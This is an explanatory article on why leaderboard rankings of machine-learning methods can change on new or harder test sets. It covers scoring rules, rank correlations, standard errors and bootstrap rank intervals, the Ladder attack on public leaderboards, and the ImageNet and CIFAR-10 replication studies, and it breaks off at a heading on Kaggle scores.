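# Why methods that top open leaderboards can fail on harder, differently generated test sets

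## What does a leaderboard rank, and what would make the ranking valid?

In machine learning, researchers compare methods on a benchmark, which is a task with a set of test items and a fixed scoring rule. An open benchmark has a public test set, so anyone can run a method on it and get a score. A leaderboard is a published list of methods ranked by those scores. Researchers use leaderboards to decide which ideas to build on, and companies use them to decide which system to buy. Both rely on the ranking holding on data outside the benchmark, but sometimes the top method ranks much lower on a new test set.

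The data come in two parts, a training set and a test set. The training set contains examples with the right answers attached. Developers may use it however they like, and they adjust the method until it handles those examples well. Success on the training set proves little, since a program could memorise every answer. Developers then run the method on the test set, which should have played no part in training, and the score summarises how well it did. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which in the late 1980s turned from grand promises about machine intelligence to concrete problems, public training data and scoring on unseen items.

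Suppose a test set for detecting AI-generated images contains two generated images and eight photographs. A detector gives each image a score between 0 and 1, with a higher score indicating stronger suspicion that the image is generated. The two generated images get 0.9 and 0.4. One photograph gets 0.6, and the other seven get 0.3 or less. If scores above 0.5 are labeled as generated, the detector correctly labels one of the two generated images and seven of the eight photographs. Its accuracy is 80%, the same as that of a program that labels every image a photograph.

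Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on positive items (here the generated images) and on negative items (the photographs). The detector gets (50% + 87.5%) / 2, or about 69%, while the program that always gives the same answer gets 50%, which is chance. AUC, short for "area under the curve", also removes the need for a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a random positive item a higher number than a random negative one, and 50% is again chance. The ten images make 2 × 8 = 16 such pairs, and the detector orders 15 of them correctly, so its AUC is about 94%. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.35, balanced accuracy rises from 69% to 94%, but AUC stays the same. Two leaderboards could therefore rank the same detectors differently on the same images only because one uses AUC and the other uses accuracy at a fixed threshold.

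### Score, ranking and capability

People tend to take a headline score of 95% to mean that the method scored 95% on this leaderboard's test set, that it is better than a method that scored 93%, and that it can do the task. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Taken literally, the claim about the score needs only an honest record of the test set, the scoring rule and the version of the method. But most readers take it to mean that the method would get about 95% on further items of the same kind, and that is already an inference. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the measured error of a method f on n test items as

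R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an item, yᵢ its correct label, and ℓ the penalty, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. What readers want is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over the whole population of items. The measured error is a fair estimate of it under conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka group as internal validity: the test data are independent of the method, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Anyone can check the number of items. Independence is harder, because a public test set is available to every developer from the day of its release.

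The ranking claim can hold even if a test set has some wrong labels or is unusually hard, because both methods may lose points together. But the two-point gap has to be larger than chance would produce, and evaluators often don't check this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Calling a method "better" without qualification also requires external validity, meaning that a result on one test set holds on other test sets for the same task. The only direct evidence for that comes from running the same methods on those other sets.

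An evaluator who claims that a method can do the task also needs construct validity, which means that the score measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, to distinguish the ability from the task and the scoring rule. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer. A poor choice of task or scoring rule can make the score a bad measure of the ability. For instance, examiners writing a calculator-free exam choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict performance with larger numbers. About half of the benchmarks in the review (53.4%) came with evidence of construct validity.

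### Comparing two orders

Rank correlations measure how closely the ranking on new data matches the original. They run from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the order reversed). Here are the accuracies, in per cent, of five hypothetical methods on an open test set and three possible new ones.

| Method | Open test set | New set P | New set Q | New set R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 75 | 90 | 71 |
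| B | 93 | 73 | 94 | 78 |
| C | 90 | 70 | 92 | 74 |
| D | 86 | 66 | 80 | 62 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 88 | 65 |
| Mean | 88.8 | 68.8 | 88.8 | 70.0 |

Take the open test set and set R. On the open set the order is A, B, C, D, E; on R it is B, C, A, E, D. Spearman's rho starts from how many places each method moved. A moved two places and each of the others moved one, so the squares of the moves are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 8. With n methods and no ties,

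rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

Kendall's tau depends on how many pairs of methods keep the same order on both sets. Five methods make ten pairs. Here, seven pairs keep their order and three switch (A and B, A and C, D and E), so tau = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

The tau of 0.4 and the rho of 0.6 describe the same reordering on different scales, so the lower number doesn't indicate worse agreement. Rho squares each method's change in rank, so one large drop lowers it more than several small ones. Tau is easier to interpret because (1 − tau)/2 is the share of pairs that changed places, 30% in this case. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for methods that learn from tables containing text, uses this interpretation: an expected tau of 0.86 between two independent benchmarks of 54 datasets each means that about 7% of pairs disagree. Neither measure gives extra weight to the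 top of the list, so a rho of 0.6 is little help to a company that buys whichever method ranks first. It would have bought A, which is third on set R. With only five methods, chance alone can also shift either number substantially.

Sets P and Q separate a fall in scores from a change of order, which people often confuse. On P, every method scores 20 points lower than on the open set, but the order is unchanged and both correlations are exactly 1. On Q, the mean is 88.8, the same as on the open set, but the methods rank in the same order as on set R, and tau is 0.4. So neither a fall in average accuracy nor a steady average is evidence of whether the leaderboard's order holds on a harder set. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) compared the two effects on real data by drawing test samples that differed in properties such as difficulty and noise. These differences affected rankings less than absolute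 performance, and a large effect on one did not consistently accompany a large effect on the other.

A ranking also separates methods poorly when their scores are all near the maximum or minimum. On MNIST, an old benchmark of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, which leaves almost no room for a better method to score higher. This is called a ceiling effect. A floor effect occurs when nearly every method fails on nearly every item. A stress test is a test set deliberately built to be harder than the usual one or to differ from it in a known way. It can remove a ceiling effect, but if it is too hard, it can create a floor effect.

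### Rankings as the main product

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt (2026) argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, not the measurement of them. Hardt gave the reasoning in an earlier essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the order of the models does to a surprising degree, as with ImageNet, the image-classification benchmark that dominated the 2010s. The order is also what matters to a researcher choosing between two designs.

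The position also explains why competing on public test sets could still be useful. Statistics textbooks tell experimenters to keep the test set hidden and use it sparingly, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet and competed on them for years. According to the textbooks, this should have invalidated the results, and arguably it did invalidate the absolute scores. But if the ranking of methods mostly survived, the field could still tell good ideas from bad ones.

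Two limits on this seem important. The first is that the evidence comes from retrained models. In Hardt's most striking example, researchers trained the ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset, and got the same ranking. That is good evidence about designs, but weaker evidence about a finished product, such as an image detector that its developer trained once and that is now used on images from a source it has never encountered, because the detector is not retrained on the new data.

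The other limit Hardt states is that language models train on huge collections of web text, and outsiders do not know how much of it resembled the test. A worse model may score higher because it was better prepared. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) report that existing language-model benchmarks rank models inconsistently even when they test similar skills, so they give every model the same benchmark-specific training before the test. On leaderboards that merge many tasks into one list, adding a few weak models can also change the order at the top. Hardt's view is therefore best read as a well-supported generalisation about equally prepared methods on a single task.

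### What it takes to infer more

Even a perfectly stable ranking may measure the wrong thing. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of common-sense tests, points out that a cleaned-up benchmark can agree closely with the original because the cleaning left every model's relative advantage unchanged. In that case, the agreement would not be evidence that either version measures common sense.

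Freiesleben and Zezulka give the most orderly account of what else an evaluator has to show. They treat validity as a property of how scores are interpreted, not of the benchmark itself. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the inference I. The evaluator states the inference, lists the assumptions it needs, gathers evidence for and against them, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. They call this whole process "construct validity" and include external validity in it, so their use of the term is broader than the one above.

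Their main example is whether success on ImageNet amounts to progress on image classification. Beyond the conditions for estimating expected error, they require that results hold up across related problems, data and scoring rules, and that the benchmark represents the task properly. ImageNet only partly meets the last condition. Of its 1,000 classes, 120 are dog breeds. Each image has a single correct label, though around 20% of the images could plausibly take several. The scoring rule gives credit if the right label is among five guesses, so "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counts as correct for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that nobody should read ImageNet error rates as error rates on image classification in general. They do accept the more modest inference that models ranked higher on ImageNet tend to be better image classifiers,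 a position close to Hardt's.

For a ranking to guide a practical decision, Freiesleben and Zezulka require that the scoring rule reflect the real costs of mistakes and that the test conditions match those of use. GraphCast, a neural network for weather forecasting, beat an operational physics-based system on several measures in the benchmark WeatherBench. But an energy company planning backup supply needs estimates of uncertainty, which GraphCast does not give. Overestimating sunshine also costs such a company more than underestimating it, and the default scoring rule does not account for this difference. The ranking may therefore be correct for forecast error and still mislead the company.

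Low scores should be interpreted as carefully as high ones. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 submissions used survey data on more than 4,200 families to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best result for any outcome was 0.23. This would show that lives are inherently unpredictable only if the methods were close to the best possible and the survey had missed nothing relevant. Later interviews with some of the families revealed things it had missed, such as one child's strong support from people outside the immediate family.

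Claims about the general abilities of language models need the most evidence. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite set of items can represent something as vague as "language understanding". One way to test such labels is to check whether benchmarks with the same label rank models similarly and those with different labels rank them less similarly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using Spearman's rho to compare rankings of 53 models across 56 benchmarks. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed as closely with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with each other. Answer format and scoring predicted agreement between benchmarks better than shared ability did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

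Desai and colleagues' clearest single case is BBQ, a test of social bias. Its accuracy score ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model could miss it through prejudice or through poor reasoning. They caution that a single general ability may drive performance on many benchmarks at once, which would make the benchmarks' rankings agree even if each also measured something distinct.

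When a new test set does change the order, there are several possible causes, and more than one can be at work in the same case:

- Chance: another draw of items gives another winner, as when resampling the Fragile Families test data changed the top model for school grades more than half the time.
- Adaptive overfitting: developers pick methods by their scores on the same test set again and again, and part of the gain exists only on that set.
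- Contamination: the training data of some methods contain the test items, or close copies of them.
- Shortcuts: a method relies on a feature that predicts the label on one benchmark but has no necessary connection with the task.
- The test-set generator: the program, model or collection procedure that produced the items and labels happens to suit some methods better than others.
- Difficulty: harder items separate methods that were level near the ceiling, or defeat one method sooner than another.
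- Tuning to the leaderboard: developers fit a submission to the scoring rule, the answer format or the rules of entry, and the gain disappears where those differ.

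## How much of a change in rank is chance?

In the five-method example above, method A led on the open test set and came third on set R. Contamination or a shortcut could explain the drop, but so could chance, since another batch of items from the same source would have given somewhat different scores. An evaluator therefore has to estimate how much scores vary by chance before looking for another cause.

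### The standard error of one score

Suppose a method would answer a fraction p of all possible items correctly. On one random item it scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The average score is p, and the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

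SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For an accuracy of 80% on 500 items, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. A measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true score about 95% of the time, so the 95% interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many items.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this calculation for tests of language models and states the assumption that a benchmark's questions are a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. Without that assumption there is nothing to estimate, because the score on those particular 500 items is 80%.

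### Two methods on the same items

Suppose method A scores 80% and method B scores 78%. If each were tested on its own 500 random items, the variances of their scores would add, and the 2-point gap would have a standard error of 2.6 points. But on a leaderboard both methods usually answer the same items, and they mostly succeed and fail on the same ones. If exactly one method is right on 60 of the 500 items (12%), a 2-point lead, or 10 items, means that A is right on 35 of those 60 and B on 25.

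Now take A's score minus B's on each item. The difference is 1 on 35 items, −1 on 25 and 0 on the remaining 440. If d is the share of items on which the methods disagree and δ is the gap, the squared difference averages d and the difference itself averages δ. Its variance is therefore d − δ², and

SE = √((d − δ²)/n) = √((0.12 − 0.0004)/500) ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5 points. The gap is only 1.3 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from 1 point in B's favour to 5 points in A's. A fair coin tossed 60 times splits at least as unevenly as 35 to 25 about a quarter of the time. So these 500 items do not establish that A is better.

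A 2-point gap with the same rate of disagreement would reach 1.96 standard errors at n = 1.96² × 0.1196/0.02², or about 1,150 items. But even if A's true lead is 2 points, the lead measured on a fresh set of 1,150 items will miss that threshold about half the time, because it will fall below 2 points. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, plans for 2.80 standard errors instead, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a true lead. This would require about 2,350 items in the example.

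Items that both methods get right, or both get wrong, don't help show which method is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about long videos, points out that the smallest detectable gap on a benchmark therefore depends on which two methods are compared. It is smaller when the two methods seldom disagree. The audit also warns that finding "no significant difference" on 200 items establishes very little.

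*PolyRoute* (2026), a twelve-language benchmark with 322 test items, applies a stricter version of this test (at the 1% level, with 80% power) to its own leaderboard. Any two of its five best fine-tuned systems differ, on average, on 3.6% of the items. The smallest gap the benchmark can reliably detect between them is also 3.6 points, so one system would have to win every item on which the two differ. The largest actual gap is 2.8 points. Each language has only about 26 items, and with so few, two systems that disagree on a quarter of them would need a gap of 34 points, when the largest possible gap is 25. *PolyRoute* therefore doesn't rank systems by language.

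Many leaderboards publish only overall accuracies, so readers cannot compute d. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error of a gap is close to the standard error of a single score. Readers can therefore use the single-score error as a rough estimate. In the example above, this estimate is 1.8 points instead of 1.5, which is close enough to show that a 2-point lead is doubtful.

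### Related items and repeated answers

These formulas assume that items are independent, but in many benchmarks they aren't. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several questions at once. When Miller accounted for this dependence, the standard error of a model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

A lead can look safer than it is when test questions are related. Kotawala examined the top ten models on one leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The fourth model led the fifth by 6.6 points, which 432 independent questions would have been enough to establish. But the lead came mainly from particular subjects, and accounting for this raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the test contains. Of the nine pairs of adjacent models, four fell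 short of Kotawala's standard when all questions were treated as independent, and six did after the correction. The correction is rough, since other ways of grouping the questions gave five or nine pairs, but it still seems safer than assuming that all 12,032 questions are independent.

Language models add another source of noise, because the same model can answer the same question differently on another try. Evaluators sometimes run a benchmark five times and report the spread as the error bar. Wang points out that this spread captures only the noise from repeated answers, not the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging over many answers to each question removes only the noise from repeated answers. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 8 points for the difference to be statistically significant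 with one answer per problem, and by 2 to 4 points with averaging.

### Why neighbours swap places

If ten methods have true accuracies spaced half a point apart, and every pair disagrees on about 12% of the items in a 500-item test, the standard error of each measured gap is about 1.5 points. That is three times the true gap between neighbours, so each neighbouring pair comes out in the wrong order on about 37% of test sets. On average, about three of the nine neighbouring pairs will be reversed. The best method will still beat the worst, which is 4.5 points below it, more than 99% of the time. Image detectors that all score near 50% on new material are as hard to separate as these neighbours, so their order means little.

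A bootstrap gives an interval for each method's rank. The evaluator draws a new test set at random from the existing items, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then ranks the methods on this set and repeats the process thousands of times. A method's 80% rank interval is the range that contains at least 80% of its ranks across these test sets.

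*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) applies resampling to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks. In its February 2026 snapshot of 173 systems, two tied for first place with 79.2%. They came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, while the third-placed system came first in 26.4%. Both leaders had rank intervals from 1 to 6, and the two systems tied for ninth had intervals from 5 to 21. The data could not separate the 13 systems in the top tier.

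Chance also inflates the winning score, because the method at the top of a crowded leaderboard has probably been lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues estimate that it adds 0.9 points to the scores of the SWE-bench Verified leaders. The top score there rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. To check their correction for this inflation, they repeatedly split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, picked the leader on one half and scored it again on the other. The leader's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and 0.73 after it. A small drop for the top method on a new test set should therefore be expected even when nothing is wrong.

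The ordinary bootstrap is unreliable where leaderboards are most crowded, because it treats the observed gaps between methods as the true ones. When two methods are really tied, a gap due only to chance looks real in every resample. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) ran simulations with ties among the methods and found that bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time. Xu and colleagues address this by drawing fewer tasks in each resample than the benchmark contains, which probably makes their intervals too wide for methods that do differ.

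Neuhof and Benjamini instead test every pair of methods, correct for the number of tests, and count how many others each method is significantly better or worse than. If one of ten methods is significantly worse than two others and significantly better than five, its rank interval is 3 to 5. In the same simulations with ties, these intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time. They also applied the procedure to 15 language models on MMLU, a 57-subject knowledge test. It found clear groups in high-school macroeconomics but could not separate any of the models in abstract algebra.

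A cruder check, common in published tables, is whether the intervals of two scores overlap. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) used it on 39 models in *MÖVE*, a German benchmark for public administration. On question answering, only two of the 38 pairs of models adjacent in rank had intervals that didn't overlap, and 16 models shared the top tier. The data could probably separate more models than this, because the check ignores pairing. In the example with A and B, A's interval with 2,350 items would be 78.4% to 81.6% and B's would be 76.3% to 79.7%. These intervals overlap, even though the paired gap is 2.8 standard errors.

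### The error of a rank correlation

Rank correlations are uncertain too, and here the sample size is the number of methods. Six methods can finish in 720 different orders, all equally likely if the rankings on the old and new test sets are unrelated. Twelve of these orders give a rho of 0.886 or more, and another twelve give −0.886 or less, which together make up 3.3% of the total. Including the next possible values, ±0.829, raises this to 5.8%. So rho must reach about 0.89 with six methods, or about 0.65 with ten, to be significant at the 5% level (two-sided). The rho of 0.6 in the five-method example is far from significant, since 21 of the 120 possible orders give a rho at least that high.

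Passing the threshold only rules out that the two rankings are unrelated, so the width of the interval matters more. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, compared average scores on nine benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, with rankings on four other agent benchmarks. Where 20 models appeared in both rankings, Kendall's tau was 0.57, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.75. Where only six did, tau was 0.33 and the interval ran from −0.52 to 0.85, which is consistent with anything from fewer than one in ten pairs of models changing places to three quarters of them.

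Noise in the scores also keeps the correlation between two test sets below 1, even when both are drawn at random from the same source. The ten methods half a point apart would rank differently on two such draws. A correlation of 0.8 between the old test set and a new one is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the correlation between two independent draws from the old source.

### Leads that rest on a few tasks

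Many leaderboards average over tasks or datasets, and an average can hide where a lead comes from. Suppose A beats B by 20 points on one task and loses by 1 point on each of nine others. A is ahead by 1.1 points on average. Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, proposes three diagnostics that would flag this lead:

- Effect size: the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gap across tasks. Oh flags values of 0.2 or less, and A's is about 0.17.
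- Win rate: the share of tasks on which the leader is ahead. Oh flags 60% or less, and A's is 10%.
- Breakdown point: the smallest share of tasks whose removal would cost the leader its lead. Oh flags 20% or less, and A's is 10%.

Oh applied the diagnostics to every pair among the top 20 models on ten leaderboards (14 models on the two time-series forecasting leaderboards). The table gives the percentage of pairs that each diagnostic flagged.

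| Leaderboard | Effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (language models) | 23 | 34 | 35 | 39 |
| LiveBench (language models) | 22 | 39 | 36 | 44 |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 30 | 35 | 32 | 46 |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 26 | 21 | 41 | 42 |
| VBench (video generation) | 22 | 34 | 47 | 54 |
| TabArena, two classes (tables) | 28 | 38 | 59 | 61 |
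| TabArena, several classes (tables) | 44 | 42 | 52 | 59 |
| TabArena, regression (tables) | 3 | 47 | 55 | 58 |
| TSFM, absolute error (forecasting) | 29 | 46 | 57 | 62 |
| TSFM, squared error (forecasting) | 55 | 60 | 75 | 75 |

The last two rows cover the same models and datasets. Squaring the errors lets one unusual dataset dominate the average, and the share of fragile leads rises from 62% to 75%.

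On HELM MMLU, Oh also varied the number of subjects from 7 to 57, and the rates barely changed. Oh concludes that adding tasks does not reduce fragility. This makes sense because none of the three quantities systematically shrinks or grows with the number of tasks. A model that is truly better on 55% of subjects will have a win rate near 55% however many subjects there are. So the diagnostics do not measure chance the way a standard error does. A lead can be statistically solid and still fail them because it is narrow. The diagnostics are still useful here because such a lead is likely to disappear on a new test set with a different mix of tasks.

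### What more tasks cannot remove

Hardy and colleagues treat the same problem with a model of where the variation in scores comes from. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. Someone who wants to rank the language models needs differences that persist across tasks and scaffolds. For n_t tasks and n_s scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking is

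σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/n_t + σ²_MS/n_s + σ²_E/(n_t n_s)).

Here σ²_M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. σ²_MT arises because models differ in which tasks suit them, σ²_MS arises because they differ in which scaffolds suit them, and σ²_E is the remaining variance. Reliability runs from 0 to 1. Adding tasks shrinks every term divided by n_t but does not change σ²_MS/n_s. If σ²_M and σ²_MS are equal and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks. Using four scaffolds would raise this limit to 0.8.

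On the nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete systems (a given model in a given scaffold), but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the underlying models. Adding infinitely many tasks of the same kind would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability much more, from about 0.44 to 0.75.

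These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds agree on the order of the models, and for Online-Mind2Web the 95% interval ran from 0.004 to 0.577. Whatever the exact figures, a leaderboard can order the submitted systems almost perfectly and still poorly predict which model will do best in someone else's software.

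### Resampling the same items

Some benchmark developers now report how stable their rankings are. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ranked 42 language models on 899 questions from 261 disciplines, then ranked them again on each of 1,000 random halves of the questions. Kendall's tau between the half-test and full-test orders of the top ten averaged 0.89, and the leader stayed first in 94% of the draws. They also warn that gaps below about 2 points are too small to resolve.

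The warning is more informative than the correlation. The questions in each half-test also count towards the full ranking, so the two orders agree partly because they share data. In another run, Jin and colleagues kept 90% of the questions and got a tau of 0.97, which the overlap would produce on almost any benchmark. Comparing the rankings from two halves with no shared questions would have been a stricter check.

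Standard errors, paired tests and bootstraps all estimate how scores would vary over more items like those already in the test set. Splitting the test set in half doesn't change this, because both halves come from the same source. Neuhof and Benjamini can extend their intervals to a new task, but only if it comes from the same distribution as the old ones. Xu and colleagues note that contamination and selective reporting can bias scores in ways their correction does not address.

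If a detector scores 95% on 100,000 images, half of them photographs and half from a single image generator, the standard error is 0.07 points. But for predicting how the detector will do on other generators, the sample size is one. In the terms used by Hardy and colleagues, the variance between generators is divided by the number of generators, which here is 1. Estimating that variance requires images from a second generator, no matter how many times these images are resampled.

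## Do rankings survive a fresh test set made by the same recipe?

The simplest way to test a ranking on new data is to make a second test set by the same recipe, with items from the same source and the same rules for selecting and labelling them. This directly checks for adaptive overfitting, in which part of a method's gain exists only on the test set that developers used to choose it. If that part is large, the leaders should lose much of their advantage on the new set.

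### How much damage reuse could do

Suppose developers settle on k methods before anyone sees a score, then run them all on n items. For one method, the probability that measured accuracy differs from true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that this happens to at least one of the k methods is at most k times as large. Setting 2k exp(−2ε²n) to 5% and solving for ε gives

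ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n)).

With 10,000 items, this margin is 1.4 points for one method, 2.0 for 100 methods, 2.5 for 10,000 and 3.0 for a million. For k methods and n items, it scales as √(log k / n), so a test set can evaluate a huge number of methods as long as nobody uses the scores to design them.

Leaderboard participants use their scores to decide what to submit next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that exploits this without any machine learning. Say the task is to label 4,000 items as 0 or 1, and the organiser hides the right answers but reports each submission's accuracy. A participant submits 1,000 lists of coin flips, which score around 50%, with the luckiest getting about 52.6%. The participant then keeps the lists that scored at least 50%, roughly half of them, and submits their majority vote on each item. These lists beat chance by only about 0.6 percentage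 points on average, but the small advantages add up over 500 votes. The majority vote scores about 61% on the leaderboard's items, but would still be right only about half the time on any others.

Blum and Hardt prove that the inflation from this attack is at least of order √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples, so four times as many submissions roughly double it. Rounding the scores helps only if it is coarser than about 1/√n, which is 1.6 points here. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, rounded to 0.001 points, which is too fine to help.

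Their remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Most of the coin-flip lists then produce no new score. Each record makes the next one less likely, so only about log k of the lists set one, and the inflation falls back to order √(log k / n). The guarantee is weaker for an arbitrary strategy, with an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The proof uses the fact that accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a margin of η allows at most about 1/η records. This limits how many different sequences of feedback a participant could see, and therefore how many methods the feedback could lead to.

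The guarantee covers only the best score so far and assumes one account per participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten because there was little overfitting to prevent.

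### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The attack is a worst case, since ordinary researchers are trying to improve their methods, not to extract the answers. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known check on how ordinary research had affected test sets, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, after almost ten years of heavy use. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the collection that had supplied the originals. Two of the researchers labelled the images, a job paid students had done for the original set. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period. At least ten paid online workers judged whether each photograph showed its supposed class, following instructions close to the original ones.

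Every model scored lower on the new images. Accuracy dropped 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues equate the ImageNet drop to about five years of progress. The rankings hardly changed, as these ImageNet models show.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
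| NASNet (large) | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 23 | 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 65 | 65 |

The change at the top means little, because the top two scores are equal to one decimal place and each has an interval of about ±0.9 points. The agreement over the whole list is also less impressive than it looks, because scores range from 21% to 83% and the order was therefore unlikely to change much.

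The size of each model's drop is better evidence. A straight line fits the scores closely on both benchmarks:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

On CIFAR-10, a model at 90% would fall to 79.4% on the new test set and one at 95% to about 87.9%, so a 5-point lead would grow to about 8.5 points. Adaptive overfitting would shrink the lead instead, because the later, higher-scoring models came after more rounds of tuning on the old test set and so should have lost more than the early ones.

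Chance cannot explain the drop either, because it accounts for only about 1 point on 10,000 images. The remaining explanation is that the new images differ from the old ones, despite the care taken to match them. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test set, which differed only in how many workers had agreed that an image showed its class. When average agreement was 73%, close to the 71% they measured for the original images, the models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original set. At 85% agreement they scored 3.2 points lower, and at 93% they scored 2.1 points higher. All the images came from the same pool and had correct labels, yet the choice of version moved the average score by about 14 points, as much as the range among the convolutional networks that followed AlexNet. The linear pattern held in all three versions.

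With about ten workers per image, measured agreement is noisy. Some images that seem to match the originals will have scored high by chance and will really be less clear. This could make the closest version harder than intended, so its 11.8-point drop may overstate the effect of moving to new photographs.

Recht and colleagues also give a simple model of how scores can fall without a change of order. Each image has a difficulty τ and each method a skill s, and the method gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the method's accuracy is

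Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

With μ = 0 and σ = 1, methods with skills of 1.5 and 1.0 score 85.6% and 76.0%. If the mean difficulty μ rises to 0.5, they score 76.0% and 63.8%. Both scores fall, but the better method's score falls less, and no choice of μ and σ can reverse their order. But the model assumes that all methods find the same images hard. The order can change only if the methods have different weaknesses and the new test set exposes one weakness more than another.

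One form of adaptive overfitting could have gone undetected in this experiment. If years of tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, all the scores would have dropped by similar amounts and the ranking would have stayed the same. Ruling that out requires two test sets that are truly drawn at random from the same pool.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

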